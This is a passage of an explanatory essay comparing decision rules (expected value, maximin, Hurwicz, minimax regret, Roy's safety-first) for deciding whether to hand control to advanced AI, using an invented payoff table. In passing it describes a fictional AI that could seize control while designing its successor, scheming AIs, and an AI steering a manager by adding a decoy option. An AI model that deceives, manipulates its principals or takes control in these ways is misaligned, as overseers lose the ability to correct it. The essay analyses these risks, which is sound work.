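# Should decisions to hand control to advanced AI use worst-case floors or expected value?

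## What is being decided when control is handed to AI

Decision theorists study how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know, and they have long disagreed about cases where one option has the best average result and another has the best guaranteed result. Whether to give artificial intelligence (AI) systems authority over important decisions, when people could not easily take that authority back, is a new and very large case of this kind. Such a transfer is called a *handover* (or "handoff"). The danger is that the AI may be misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those of the people who rely on it, and nobody knows how likely this is for an advanced system. Some people would weigh every outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average. Others would first secure a tolerable worst case and only then consider the gains.

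As of late 2026, AI companies already hand much of their research work to their own systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People also now debate publicly whether to hand control to AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned and well tested, while the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls human control "non-negotiable".

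### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over *trust* from handing over *decisions*, which people tend to confuse. People hand over trust when an AI could seriously harm them if it chose to, and they have to rely on its not choosing to because they cannot check it well enough or stop it in time. They hand over decisions when the AI makes the choices in practice, even if a human still signs off on them.

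People already hand both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. A programmer who lets Anthropic's model Claude write most of a codebase, knowing it could slip in security holes unnoticed, has handed over a little trust. If the same programmer stops thinking about how to organise the program and accepts whatever Claude suggests unless it is plainly absurd, they have handed over some decisions too.

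Kokotajlo illustrates the large versions with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress. In September 2027 of the story, a system named Agent-4, which already helps run its developer's network security, gets the job of designing and aligning its own successor. If Agent-4 has bad aims, it and its descendants could plausibly end up controlling the world. This is a handover of trust, even though the AIs keep obeying orders from human executives and politicians for months afterwards. The handover of decisions happens in July 2028, in a happier branch of the story. An obedient AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the human committee that formally commands it doesn't object, because every time the committee objected before, it ended up agreeing that it had been wrong.

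Kokotajlo compares that committee to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the Vizier. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole had drawn a similar distinction in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. The 2026 paper *Behavioural feasible set* applies this distinction to AI decision support, where a system that selects the options a manager sees and frames the trade-offs between them can steer the decision without any formal right to make it. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay asked about a president who makes every decision himself but relies on briefings that Agent-4 wrote, which starts to look like a disguised handover of decisions.

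The two forms can occur separately. It is possible to describe a world in which AIs make all the important decisions but are watched so closely by other AIs and human monitors that they could not seize power, though Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine. An AI might also deserve trust and still be a poor choice to put in charge. Kokotajlo's example is a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate might never lie to the board and might leave quietly when fired, yet have a different philosophy and appetite for risk, and so take the organisation somewhere the board never wanted to go.

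According to Kokotajlo, people would hand over trust to AIs on a large scale mostly because the alternatives might be worse. Two countries in an arms race and close to war might judge that AIs would manage the crisis better than they can. They might also want AIs to enforce an agreement that neither side would trust the other's humans to keep.

Not everyone thinks the concept is precise enough to use. Another commenter pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet it would be odd to say the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. The commenter also doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels clearly like handing over trust. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and said he was somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. He had already described both forms as spectra, which vary with how easily the AIs could take over and how much latitude they have.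 The doubt about whether there will be a clear decision seems more serious, because people can't apply a decision rule unless they notice that they are making a decision.

### Reversibility and partial delegation

A handover is reversible to the extent that people could take the decisions back. To do that, they need the legal right, an AI that will comply, and enough remaining skill to do the work themselves.

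The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes several ways AIs might voluntarily return decisions to people. They might finish the limited job they had taken on, find that they cannot make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability, or know that they are misaligned and be honest enough about it to step aside. The essay concludes that such a return is likely enough to plan for, so people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

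A reader replied that keeping the institutions would probably not be enough. People who only review an AI's proposals stop practising how to produce them, and their reviews can still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the job themselves. Nothing exposes this loss while the AIs perform well. Research on automation gives this worry some support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to argue that long use of AI wears down the mental capacities that oversight requires, and that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

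In *partial delegation*, an AI gets authority over some decisions, or within set limits, and people keep the rest. People already delegate this way to other people. As Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, people let financial advisers invest for them despite fees they would rather not pay, and leave medical decisions to doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. The advisers and doctors are not perfectly aligned with the people they serve, but they know more, and their authority covers only some decisions.

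With AI, control can be divided task by task. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the safety group Redwood Research, describes a spectrum that runs from treating an AI as though it were actively plotting against people, with safeguards to match, to using it for everything with no effective safeguards left. In between, people might defer to it entirely on some tasks while keeping it under guard, or doing the work themselves, on others. OpenAI's account of its own laboratory in September 2026 fits the middle of that range, with agents carrying out well-defined research tasks while people set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. How long the handover stays partial depends on whether those people still exercise their own judgement, which Mitchell and colleagues doubt.

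### A table of payoffs

A small numerical example helps to compare rules for making this choice. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is, all things considered, for the people choosing. Payoffs here range from 0, a permanent catastrophe, to 100, the best available outcome. The example has three options and two possible states of the world.

| Option | AI is aligned | AI is misaligned |
|---|---:|---:|
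| Keep control | 40 | 40 |
| Partial delegation | 75 | 25 |
| Full handover | 100 | 0 |

The numbers are invented. They estimate nothing about any real system, and their only job is to make the rules give different answers.

Keeping control scores 40 in both columns because an AI without authority cannot use it well or badly. It scores 40 rather than 100 because people who decline to rely on AI miss out on what it could have done for them. Partial delegation provides much of the benefit if the AI is aligned. If the AI is misaligned, people end up worse off than before but can still recover. Full handover means permanently giving the AI both trust and control over decisions.

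The gap between the two columns therefore widens from 0 to 50 to 100 as the AI gets more authority. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) found the same pattern in a more careful model. A designer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned chooses which facts about patients to reveal to it, and the AI predicts who needs treatment. Revealing more increases both the benefit from an aligned AI and the harm from a misaligned one.

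The table leaves a lot out. Misalignment comes in degrees, but the right-hand column would include both an honest AI with slightly different values and one scheming to take over, which is a much bigger problem. The table also shows only one of the many kinds of partial delegation.

### Taking the average

A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is. The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A fair coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of 5, although no single toss pays 5.

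Let p be the probability that the AI is misaligned, so that 1 − p is the probability that it is aligned. Then:

- Keep control: 40, whatever p is.
- Partial delegation: 75 × (1 − p) + 25 × p = 75 − 50p.
- Full handover: 100 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 100 − 100p.

Full handover has the highest expected value when p is 0, but its value falls fastest as p rises. It equals the value of partial delegation when 100 − 100p = 75 − 50p, at p = 0.5. Partial delegation equals keeping control when 75 − 50p = 40, at p = 0.7. Someone who maximises expected value will therefore hand over fully when p is below 0.5, delegate partially when p is between 0.5 and 0.7, and keep control when p is above 0.7.

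| Probability of misalignment | Keep control | Partial delegation | Full handover | Best average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 70 | 90 | Full handover |
| 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 60 | Full handover |
| 0.6 | 40 | 45 | 40 | Partial delegation |
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 10 | Keep control |

In the row for 0.6, keeping control and handing everything over tie at 40, and partial delegation beats both with 45.

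This arithmetic uses the sizes of the gaps between payoffs as well as their order, so a rise from 0 to 25 counts exactly as much as a rise from 75 to 100. Anyone who thinks escaping permanent catastrophe matters more than that would need to change the numbers in the table before averaging them.

### When nobody can defend a value for p

All of this requires a value for p, and sometimes a good one is available. An insurer with records of a hundred thousand houses can estimate how many will burn next year, and a casino can calculate the odds of any roll of the dice. When people know the probabilities or can estimate them well, they face *risk*. Under *deep uncertainty*, also called Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot defend any single set of probabilities for them.

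Handing a society's decisions to AI looks much more like deep uncertainty. There are no past cases to count, and informed people disagree widely. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), opens with two views of the risk. It cites the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task) with anything like current techniques leads to human extinction, and reports that some other leading experts put the chance of extinction at 10%. Redwood Research is more hopeful about AIs that start out well prepared for the job, and gives them a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with a small or moderate head start (question mark in the original).

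None of these figures is exactly p, because extinction is a narrower event than misalignment and Redwood's estimate assumes that the hardest early work has gone well. If we used them as p in the table anyway, a value near 1 would favour keeping control, and a value of 0.1 would favour full handover by a wide margin. Even if the defensible estimates run only from 0.2 to 0.8, they fall on both sides of each boundary, so averaging does not settle the choice until somebody picks a value for p.

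Moreover, p may not be a fixed quantity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, one could still try to estimate a separate p for each way of building the system, but a single figure for "AI" in general would be little help in judging any particular handover.

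### Starting from the worst case

A *worst-case floor* is a minimum result that an option must secure before its gains count. People apply such a floor when they refuse to gamble their rent money, however good the bet.

In its strictest form, the floor view compares the options only by their worst payoffs, a rule decision theorists call maximin. These are 40 for keeping control, 25 for partial delegation and 0 for full handover, so someone who follows the rule keeps control. The probability p has no effect on this choice. Even at p = 0.01, where full handover has an expected value of 99 and partial delegation 74.5, they would still keep control at 40.

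Someone who sets a lower floor, such as a guaranteed 20, would rule out full handover but accept both keeping control and partial delegation as safe enough. They could then choose between those two by comparing their gains.

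## 1921 to 1954: the first rules for choosing without probabilities

Two books published in 1921 made the difference between risk and deep uncertainty a subject of study. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight drew the distinction now named after him. In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes argued that many probabilities have no numerical value. In 1937 he listed some matters for which nobody could calculate a probability, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote, adding that practical people mostly overlook this and act as if they had done the calculation. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) says economists still do this, and he calls the habit of drawing exact predictions from weak data "incredible certitude".

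Knight and Keynes described the problem of choosing without probabilities but gave no formula for doing it. Between 1945 and 1951, statisticians and economists proposed three formulas, all alternatives to a much older one.

### Equal probabilities

The older method assigns equal probabilities to the possible states. In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that people with no reason to think one state more likely than another should treat them as equally likely, an idea Keynes named the principle of indifference. With n possible states, each gets a probability of 1/n, and an option's score is the average of its payoffs. In the handover table, keeping control scores 40, partial delegation scores (75 + 25) / 2 = 50, and full handover scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50. Partial delegation and full handover tie because equal probabilities set p, the probability of misalignment, at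 0.5.

The case for assigning equal probabilities is that people need some way to choose their probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Savage (1972) argued that people with consistent enough preferences choose as if they were averaging over outcomes with personal probabilities. Sinn (1980) complained that this leaves open which probabilities they should hold, and argued that under complete ignorance it is wise to give each of n possibilities a probability of 1/n.

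But having no idea which state is true is different from believing the states equally likely, and the difference can affect which option is best. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives the example of a robot that falls down a flight of stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. If the stairs are ten feet high, the robot has broken one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, but if they are fifteen feet high, it has broken ten, which the client won't. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one cupcake is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in both cases, and stopping to count the damage first is worth 5,001 or −4,999. With equal probabilities, stopping to count has the highest expected value, by a single point. The robot should instead go back if the probability of the higher stairs is 0.51, and carry on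 if the probability of the lower stairs is 0.51, though nobody could justify a probability to the nearest hundredth.

The best-known objection is that the answer depends on how people describe the states. Suppose we split "misaligned" into two states, one for an honest AI with slightly different values and one for a schemer, and, to keep things simple, leave their payoffs the same. Each of the three states now gets a probability of one third. Full handover drops from 50 to 33 and partial delegation from 50 to 42, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Other lists give other winners:

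| States on the list | Keep control | Partial delegation | Full handover | Best average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| One aligned, one misaligned | 40 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| One aligned, two misaligned | 40 | 42 | 33 | Partial delegation |
| One aligned, three misaligned | 40 | 38 | 25 | Keep control |
| Two aligned, one misaligned | 40 | 58 | 67 | Full handover |

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, reports that the economist Ken Binmore considers this fatal to Laplace's rule. Gustafsson thinks the objection proves too much, for reasons that depend on the rival rules.

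### Wald's worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, the strictest form of the worst-case floor, in the 1940s and developed it in a 1950 book. In the handover table, maximin favours keeping control, which guarantees 40.

According to Savage, Wald defended the rule only by saying that it might appeal to some people. Savage thought Wald owed much of the idea to John von Neumann's theory of two-player games. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it makes sense to prepare for the worst, because the opponent is trying to bring it about. Someone who follows Wald's rule treats nature as if it were that opponent. A scheming AI would resemble an opponent more than the weather does, but the uncertainty in the table is about whether the AI is misaligned in the first place, which no opponent chooses.

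Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" in a 1951 article, as quoted in slides from cemmap, a London economics centre. His more damaging objection was that someone who follows it can end up ignoring evidence. His example in the book is a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another means a certain loss of 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it breaks. Maximin favours throwing it away, which may be reasonable. But suppose the owner can test the ladder for free. Any plan to use the ladder after a good result still leaves some chance of injury if the ladder is defective. The plan's worst case is therefore worse than a certain loss of 1, so the owner throws the ladder away however well it does in the tests.

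The same thing happens with a safety test for AI. Suppose a free test passes every aligned system and wrongly passes one misaligned system in a hundred. People could plan to hand over full control if the AI passes and keep control otherwise. If the AI is aligned, the plan's payoff is 100. If it is misaligned, the average payoff is 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 0 = 39.6. Keeping control is still the maximin choice, because 39.6 is less than 40. Even a perfect test would only produce a tie, because the plan's worst payoff would then also be 40.

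A less strict floor avoids this. Someone who insisted on at least 39 in the worst case, rather than on the highest available minimum, could use the test and accept the handover.

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann found another case, which Savage discusses. A person watches tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then forecasts the next toss with a number between 0 and 1 and pays a fine equal to the square of the error. To minimize the worst expected fine, the person must say one half, even after seeing a thousand heads in a row.

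### Hurwicz's compromise

In February 1951 Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, circulated a three-page note with a less gloomy rule. The chooser picks a weight w between 0 and 1 for the worst case and gives the rest to the best case:

score = w × worst payoff + (1 − w) × best payoff

Setting w at 1 gives maximin, and setting it at 0 means looking only at the best that could happen. On the handover table the scores are:

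- Keep control: 40.
- Partial delegation: 25w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 50w.
- Full handover: 0 × w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 100w.

These are the earlier expected-value formulas with w in place of p, so the choice changes at the same two points, 0.5 and 0.7. Someone who uses Hurwicz's rule with w set at 0.6 will make the same choice as someone who uses expected value and thinks misalignment is 60% likely. Hurwicz meant w to express an attitude rather than a belief, but on this table people who can't agree on p would have just as much to argue about in choosing w.

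The match is exact because there are only two states and no option does worse when the AI is aligned. It would fail for an option whose worst payoff came with an aligned AI. It can also fail with three or more states, because the rule uses only each option's best and worst payoffs.

Hurwicz was more interested in that second feature than in his particular formula, according to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), which reconstructs his argument. He started from conditions that look reasonable. Preferences should be transitive. An option at least as good in every state should rank at least as high, and one better in every state should rank higher. The ranking shouldn't depend on which state a payoff falls in, or on whether people split a state into two with identical payoffs. Together, these conditions imply that only the best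 and worst cases count.

The proof starts with two options across three states, one paying (0, 0, 100) and the other (100, 100, 0). Each option pays the same in the first two states, so merging those states leaves (0, 100) and (100, 0). These are the same payoffs in a different order, so the options are equally good. Reordering (100, 100, 0) then shows that (0, 0, 100) is as good as (0, 100, 100). Any option paying 0, an amount in between, and 100 is no worse than (0, 0, 100) and no better than (0, 100, 100), so it is equally good too.

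Splitting "misaligned" therefore makes no difference to someone using Hurwicz's rule, but the rule has a serious drawback because it considers only the best and worst outcomes. Suppose one plan for full handover fails only if the AI is scheming, while another also fails if the AI is honest but has slightly different values. If both plans are worth 100 at best and 0 at worst, the rule ranks them equally. The post's author likes Hurwicz's approach but has come to think that looking only at the extremes is too restrictive. A reader suggested that the more basic problem is that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

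### Savage's regret

Savage's own rule compares each payoff with what people could have had. In each state, the *regret* of an option is the best payoff available in that state minus the payoff the option gives:

regret = best available payoff in the state − payoff of the option

Under minimax regret, the chooser takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. Jürg Niehans proposed this rule in 1948. Savage published his version in 1951, having at first thought the idea was Wald's. He found the word "regret" too emotional and wrote "loss" instead.

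The best payoff on the handover table is 100 if the AI is aligned and 40 if it is misaligned. Subtracting each option's payoff gives:

| Option | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep control | 100 − 40 = 60 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 60 |
| Partial delegation | 100 − 75 = 25 | 40 − 25 = 15 | 25 |
| Full handover | 100 − 100 = 0 | 40 − 0 = 40 | 40 |

Partial delegation comes out best because its largest regret, 25, is the smallest. Keeping control, the safest choice under maximin, now does worst, because giving up 60 points of benefit counts as a failure just as a catastrophe does. For the cupcake robot, the rule also picks the middle option, stopping to count, which risks a regret of 4,999, while carrying on and going back each risk 10,000.

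Evidence also matters again under the regret rule. The plan to hand over only if the AI passes the free test has a regret of 0 if the AI is aligned and 0.4 if it is misaligned, so its largest regret is 0.4, compared with 25 without the test. Savage thought the rule most persuasive when observations are easy to make and reduce the largest possible regret to a small amount. He imagined an adviser urging some other option because of long experience or a broker's tip. The chooser can reply that nobody can dispute that following the rule risks little, while the adviser's option might lose a great deal. That reply is much weaker when there is no test and the largest regret is 25 on a scale of 100.

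If people do have a single value for p, minimising expected regret ranks the options in the same order as maximising expected value, as Halpern and Leung note. An option's expected regret is the average of the best available payoffs minus the option's expected value. That average is the same for every option, so the option with the highest expected value has the lowest expected regret. The regret rule gives a different ranking only when nobody supplies a p.

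Savage also allowed the chooser to draw lots. A lottery with an 80% chance of partial delegation and a 20% chance of full handover has an expected regret of 20 in both states, which is lower than 25. Savage himself pointed out that the advice to randomise can be hard to take seriously. Someone who followed the rule in 1954 would have tossed a coin to decide whether to accept an even-money bet that petrol engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Few people would decide on a handover that way either, so the comparisons below leave out lotteries.

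### An option nobody chooses

Now add a fourth option to the table. Society could pour its resources into a crash programme of defences against hostile AI. If AI turns out to be aligned, this is an enormous waste and pays 10. If AI is misaligned, it pays 90. The best available payoff in the misaligned column rises from 40 to 90, and with it the regret of everything else in that column:

| Option | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
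|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep control | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Partial delegation | 25 | 65 | 65 |
| Full handover | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Crash defence programme | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Keeping control now ranks first. The crash programme comes joint last, but adding it has reversed the order of partial delegation and keeping control, even though their payoffs haven't changed. This is called *menu dependence*. Under maximin, Hurwicz's rule or expected value, a new option might rank first, but adding it would never change the order of the existing ones.

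The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. Savage restated it with a shopper who switches her order from chicken to duck when she learns that the butcher also has goose. He accepted that a rule that behaves like this can't be called a way of finding the best option. He defended it as a rule of thumb for cases where people can't say what "best" means, and thought the behavior would look less odd in a group. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that goose was available.

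A more ambitious defence of the rule is that the list of options is itself relevant information. Sometimes it is. In a well-known example from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, because the longer menu suggests that the cooks are skilled. But an expected-value maximiser would switch too, because the diner has learned something about the state of the world. The availability of the crash programme is no such evidence about whether the AI is aligned.

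The reply helps here only if the information is about what people could have achieved. Before the programme existed, the best possible outcome with a misaligned AI was 40, and partial delegation fell only 15 short of it. Now partial delegation falls 65 short of the best outcome. Someone who will have to answer for a missed opportunity has a reason to care about that difference, and TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend the regret rule for elected officials on roughly these grounds. But the difference gives no reason to care to anyone concerned only with how people will actually fare, since they would fare exactly as before.

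Later work specified how the ranking depends on the menu. Puppe and Schlag (2007), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, derive minimax regret from a set of axioms, one of which lets a new option affect the old ranking only if it is the single best option in some state. The crash programme meets this condition, with 90 against 40. An option paying 60 and 30 would leave every regret unchanged. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats these reversals as the sign of ambiguity in a person's behaviour. That fits the result about expected regret, since a regret minimiser with a single p would never show them, but explaining the reversals this way doesn't make them more attractive.

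Minimising regret also poses a practical risk when an AI selects the options that a manager sees, as in *Behavioural feasible set*. The AI could steer the manager towards its preferred option by adding another that nobody will choose, without having to make the preferred option look good.

### Milnor's impossible list

By 1951 there were four rules, and each gave an answer that somebody found absurd. The mathematician Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation that he published in a book in 1954, compared them by writing down conditions that a good rule ought to meet. In plain words, his main axioms were:

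- **Ordering.** The rule ranks every pair of options, and the rankings are transitive.
- **Symmetry.** The labels and order of options and states make no difference.
- **Domination.** An option that pays more in every state ranks higher.
- **Continuity.** Tiny changes in the payoffs never overturn a definite preference.
- **Linearity.** Changing the units or the zero point of the payoff scale makes no difference.
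- **Convexity.** If two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is no worse.
- **Row adjunction.** Adding an option does not reorder the old ones.
- **Column linearity.** A bonus or penalty that arrives in one state whatever people choose makes no difference.
- **Column duplication.** Splitting a state into two with identical payoffs makes no difference.

No rule can meet them all. The handover table illustrates the argument, with payoffs of (75, 25) for partial delegation and (100, 0) for full handover. Symmetry and row adjunction together imply that rearranging one option's payoffs among the states doesn't change how good it is, so we can rewrite the pairs in ascending order as (25, 75) and (0, 100). By column linearity, we can subtract the smaller number in each column from both options, which leaves (25, 0) and (0, 25). Both become (0, 25) when we reorder them, so partial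 delegation and full handover must be equally good. The same procedure makes any two options with the same total equally good, which already amounts to Laplace's rule.

Splitting "misaligned" into two states changes partial delegation to (75, 25, 25) and full handover to (100, 0, 0). Column duplication requires the two options to remain tied. Their totals are now 125 and 100, so partial delegation is as good as an option worth about 42 in every state, and full handover is as good as one worth about 33 in every state. By domination, partial delegation ranks higher, which contradicts the tie.

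Each rule escapes the contradiction by giving something up:

| Rule | Axiom it gives up | How this appears on the handover table |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Column duplication | Listing two kinds of misaligned AI breaks a tie |
| Maximin | Column linearity | A bonus of 60 if the AI is misaligned changes the choice |
| Hurwicz's rule | Column linearity, and usually convexity | With w at 0.9, the same bonus changes the choice |
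| Minimax regret | Row adjunction | The crash programme changes the choice |

Suppose people receive a bonus of 60 if the AI is misaligned, whatever they decide. Keeping control then yields 40 if the AI is aligned and 100 if it is misaligned, partial delegation yields 75 or 85, and full handover yields 100 or 60. The worst payoffs are 40, 75 and 60, so someone following maximin switches from keeping control to partial delegation, even though the bonus is the same for every option. Regrets and differences in expected value stay the same. A defender of maximin could answer that the bonus makes misalignment less bad, and that people who are protected if the AI is misaligned can reasonably take more risk.

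Hurwicz's rule violates convexity whenever it gives the best case any weight. In an example with three states, the rule gives the same score to options with payoffs of (100, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 0). A coin toss between them has expected payoffs of (50, 50, 0), which halves the best case without improving the worst, so the rule ranks the coin toss below both options.

The axioms also give worst-case thinking less support than people often suppose. Milnor showed that maximin is the only rule that satisfies a certain selection of them, but Puppe and Schlag found that his proof assumes the same range of payoffs in every state. If every payoff in a good state exceeds every payoff in a bad one, a rule can satisfy the same axioms and ignore the bad state. In the original handover table, the payoffs in the two columns overlap only at 40, which is too little to rule this out. Adding the crash programme,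 with payoffs of 10 if the AI is aligned and 90 if it is misaligned, creates enough overlap.

Gustafsson has since produced a similar contradiction without column linearity. He uses a stricter form of domination, by which an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better must rank higher. In two states, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good by symmetry. Splitting the second state in two gives (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which must still be equally good. A third option, (2, 2, 1), has the same payoffs as (1, 2, 2) in another order, so it ties with both. Yet it pays more than (2, 1, 1) in the second state and the same in the other two, so domination ranks it higher.

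Gustafsson therefore thinks the complaint about description proves too much. Splitting states doesn't affect maximin, but only because maximin violates his stricter form of domination, as it did in the perfect safety test, where it ranked a plan yielding 100 or 40 as equal to a certain 40. A rule called leximin repairs this by breaking ties on the next-worst payoff, but then it matters again how the states are divided. Gustafsson suggests separating two states whenever some possible option would lead to different outcomes in them. "Misaligned" would certainly have to be split on that test, though he admits the number of states would probably grow enormously. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the result is only as strong as its five conditions, many of which philosophers dispute.

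People still have to decide which axiom to give up. Chernoff later recalled that his own axioms had left him with only equal probabilities, and that he disliked the result enough to delay publication for several years. TU Delft's slides favour Laplace's rule because they give column duplication no weight, though they also mistakenly list it among the axioms that every rule obeys, including Laplace's. Ignoring column duplication may be reasonable for an engineer with a fixed list of states. It seems much harder to accept for a handover, because there is no natural list of the ways an AI could be misaligned, and whoever wrote the list would in effect be setting p.

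## 1952 onwards: Roy's safety-first rule and limits on the probability of disaster

Milnor compared rules for people who know nothing about the probabilities, but investors can usually estimate an average return and how widely returns vary, even if they cannot give the chance of every possible result. In 1952 the Cambridge economist A. D. Roy published a rule for investors in this position who fear ruin more than they want a high return. Harry Markowitz had published the founding paper of modern portfolio theory four months earlier. Both explained why investors hold several assets instead of one, but Markowitz's investor balances average return against variation, while Roy's mainly wants to avoid ruin. Roy doubted that anyone who asked for advice would be grateful to be told to maximise expected utility.

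### Roy's derivation

Under Roy's rule, an investor names a result d that would count as disaster, such as bankruptcy, and tries to minimize the probability of ending at or below d. The rule allows options that could end in disaster, as long as that is unlikely, whereas a worst-case floor excludes them.

Calculating the probability of disaster exactly requires the full distribution of results, which investors rarely have. Roy assumed they could estimate only the mean m and the standard deviation s, whose square is the average squared distance from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality uses these two numbers to set an upper limit on the probability of disaster.

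Suppose m is above d, and let P be the probability of disaster. Every disastrous result lies at least m − d from the mean, so its squared distance is at least (m − d)². The disasters alone therefore contribute at least P × (m − d)² to the average squared distance, which is s². Rearranging gives:

P ≤ s² / (m − d)²

The investor can't minimise P without knowing it, but can minimise the limit by choosing the option with the highest score:

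score = (m − d) / s

This is the number of standard deviations between the mean and disaster.

In the handover table, suppose that people put the probability of misalignment, p, at 0.1. Partial delegation then has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, and full handover has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30. The results for floors of 20 and 60 are:

| Floor d | Option | Roy's score | Chebyshev's limit | Exact probability of disaster |
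|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | Partial delegation | 3.33 | 9% | 0% |
| 20 | Full handover | 2.33 | 18% | 10% |
| 60 | Partial delegation | 0.67 | 225% | 10% |
| 60 | Full handover | 1.00 | 100% | 10% |

At a floor of 20, the score ranks the two options correctly, though the limits are well above the exact probabilities. At a floor of 60, the limits are useless because no probability can exceed 100%, and the score favours full handover even though the two options are equally likely to fail.

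The ranking of full handover and partial delegation changes at a floor of 50 for any p below 0.5, because the outcome of partial delegation is always halfway between that of full handover and a certain 50. If someone uses Roy's score to choose between these two options, their choice depends on where they set the floor, and their estimate of misalignment makes no difference.

The outcome of keeping control doesn't vary, so Roy's formula gives it an infinite score at any floor below 40 and ranks it first, as maximin does.

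Full handover's payoffs are all or nothing, so it would be dangerous to assume they follow a bell curve, as investors often do with returns. On a bell curve, the score gives the exact probability of disaster, and a score of 2.33 means a 1% chance. Full handover's real chance is 10%. Chebyshev's 18% at least overstates the risk rather than understating it.

### Ceilings on the probability of disaster

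With exact probabilities and a floor of 20, Roy's rule ranks keeping control and partial delegation equally, because neither can fall below the floor. In 1955 the American economist Lester Telser proposed setting a ceiling on the probability of disaster and choosing the option with the highest mean among those that meet it. A ceiling of 5% rules out full handover, and partial delegation wins with a mean of 70, against 40 for keeping control. A ceiling of 10% allows full handover, which wins with a mean of 90. A requirement that the probability of a bad result stay below a stated level is called a *chance constraint*. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper made such constraints a general planning tool in 1959.

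Shinji Kataoka turned the problem round in 1963. His chooser fixes the probability and looks for the option that meets the highest floor with at least that probability. *Chain of Antichains* (2018), a paper on digital ledgers, applies his method to dividing money among currencies and assumes a bell curve, which reduces the problem to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The handover table shows how much the required probability and the bell curve matter:

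| Option | Floor met with 95% probability | Floor met with 90% probability | Floor at 95%, assuming a bell curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep control | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Partial delegation | 25 | 75 | 45 |
| Full handover | 0 | 100 | 41 |

At 95%, Kataoka's rule favours keeping control. At 90%, it favours full handover, because people can disregard the 10% chance of misalignment. If they assumed a bell curve, they would choose partial delegation, believing it had a 95% chance of yielding at least 45, when it actually has a 10% chance of yielding 25.

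Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, objected to fixing any ceiling in advance. Someone with a ceiling of 5% must reject an option with a 5.1% chance of disaster, however much better its average is. This violates continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Arzac showed that people who care only about the mean and the probability of disaster, and who accept those axioms, must instead rank options by:

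score = mean − K × probability of disaster

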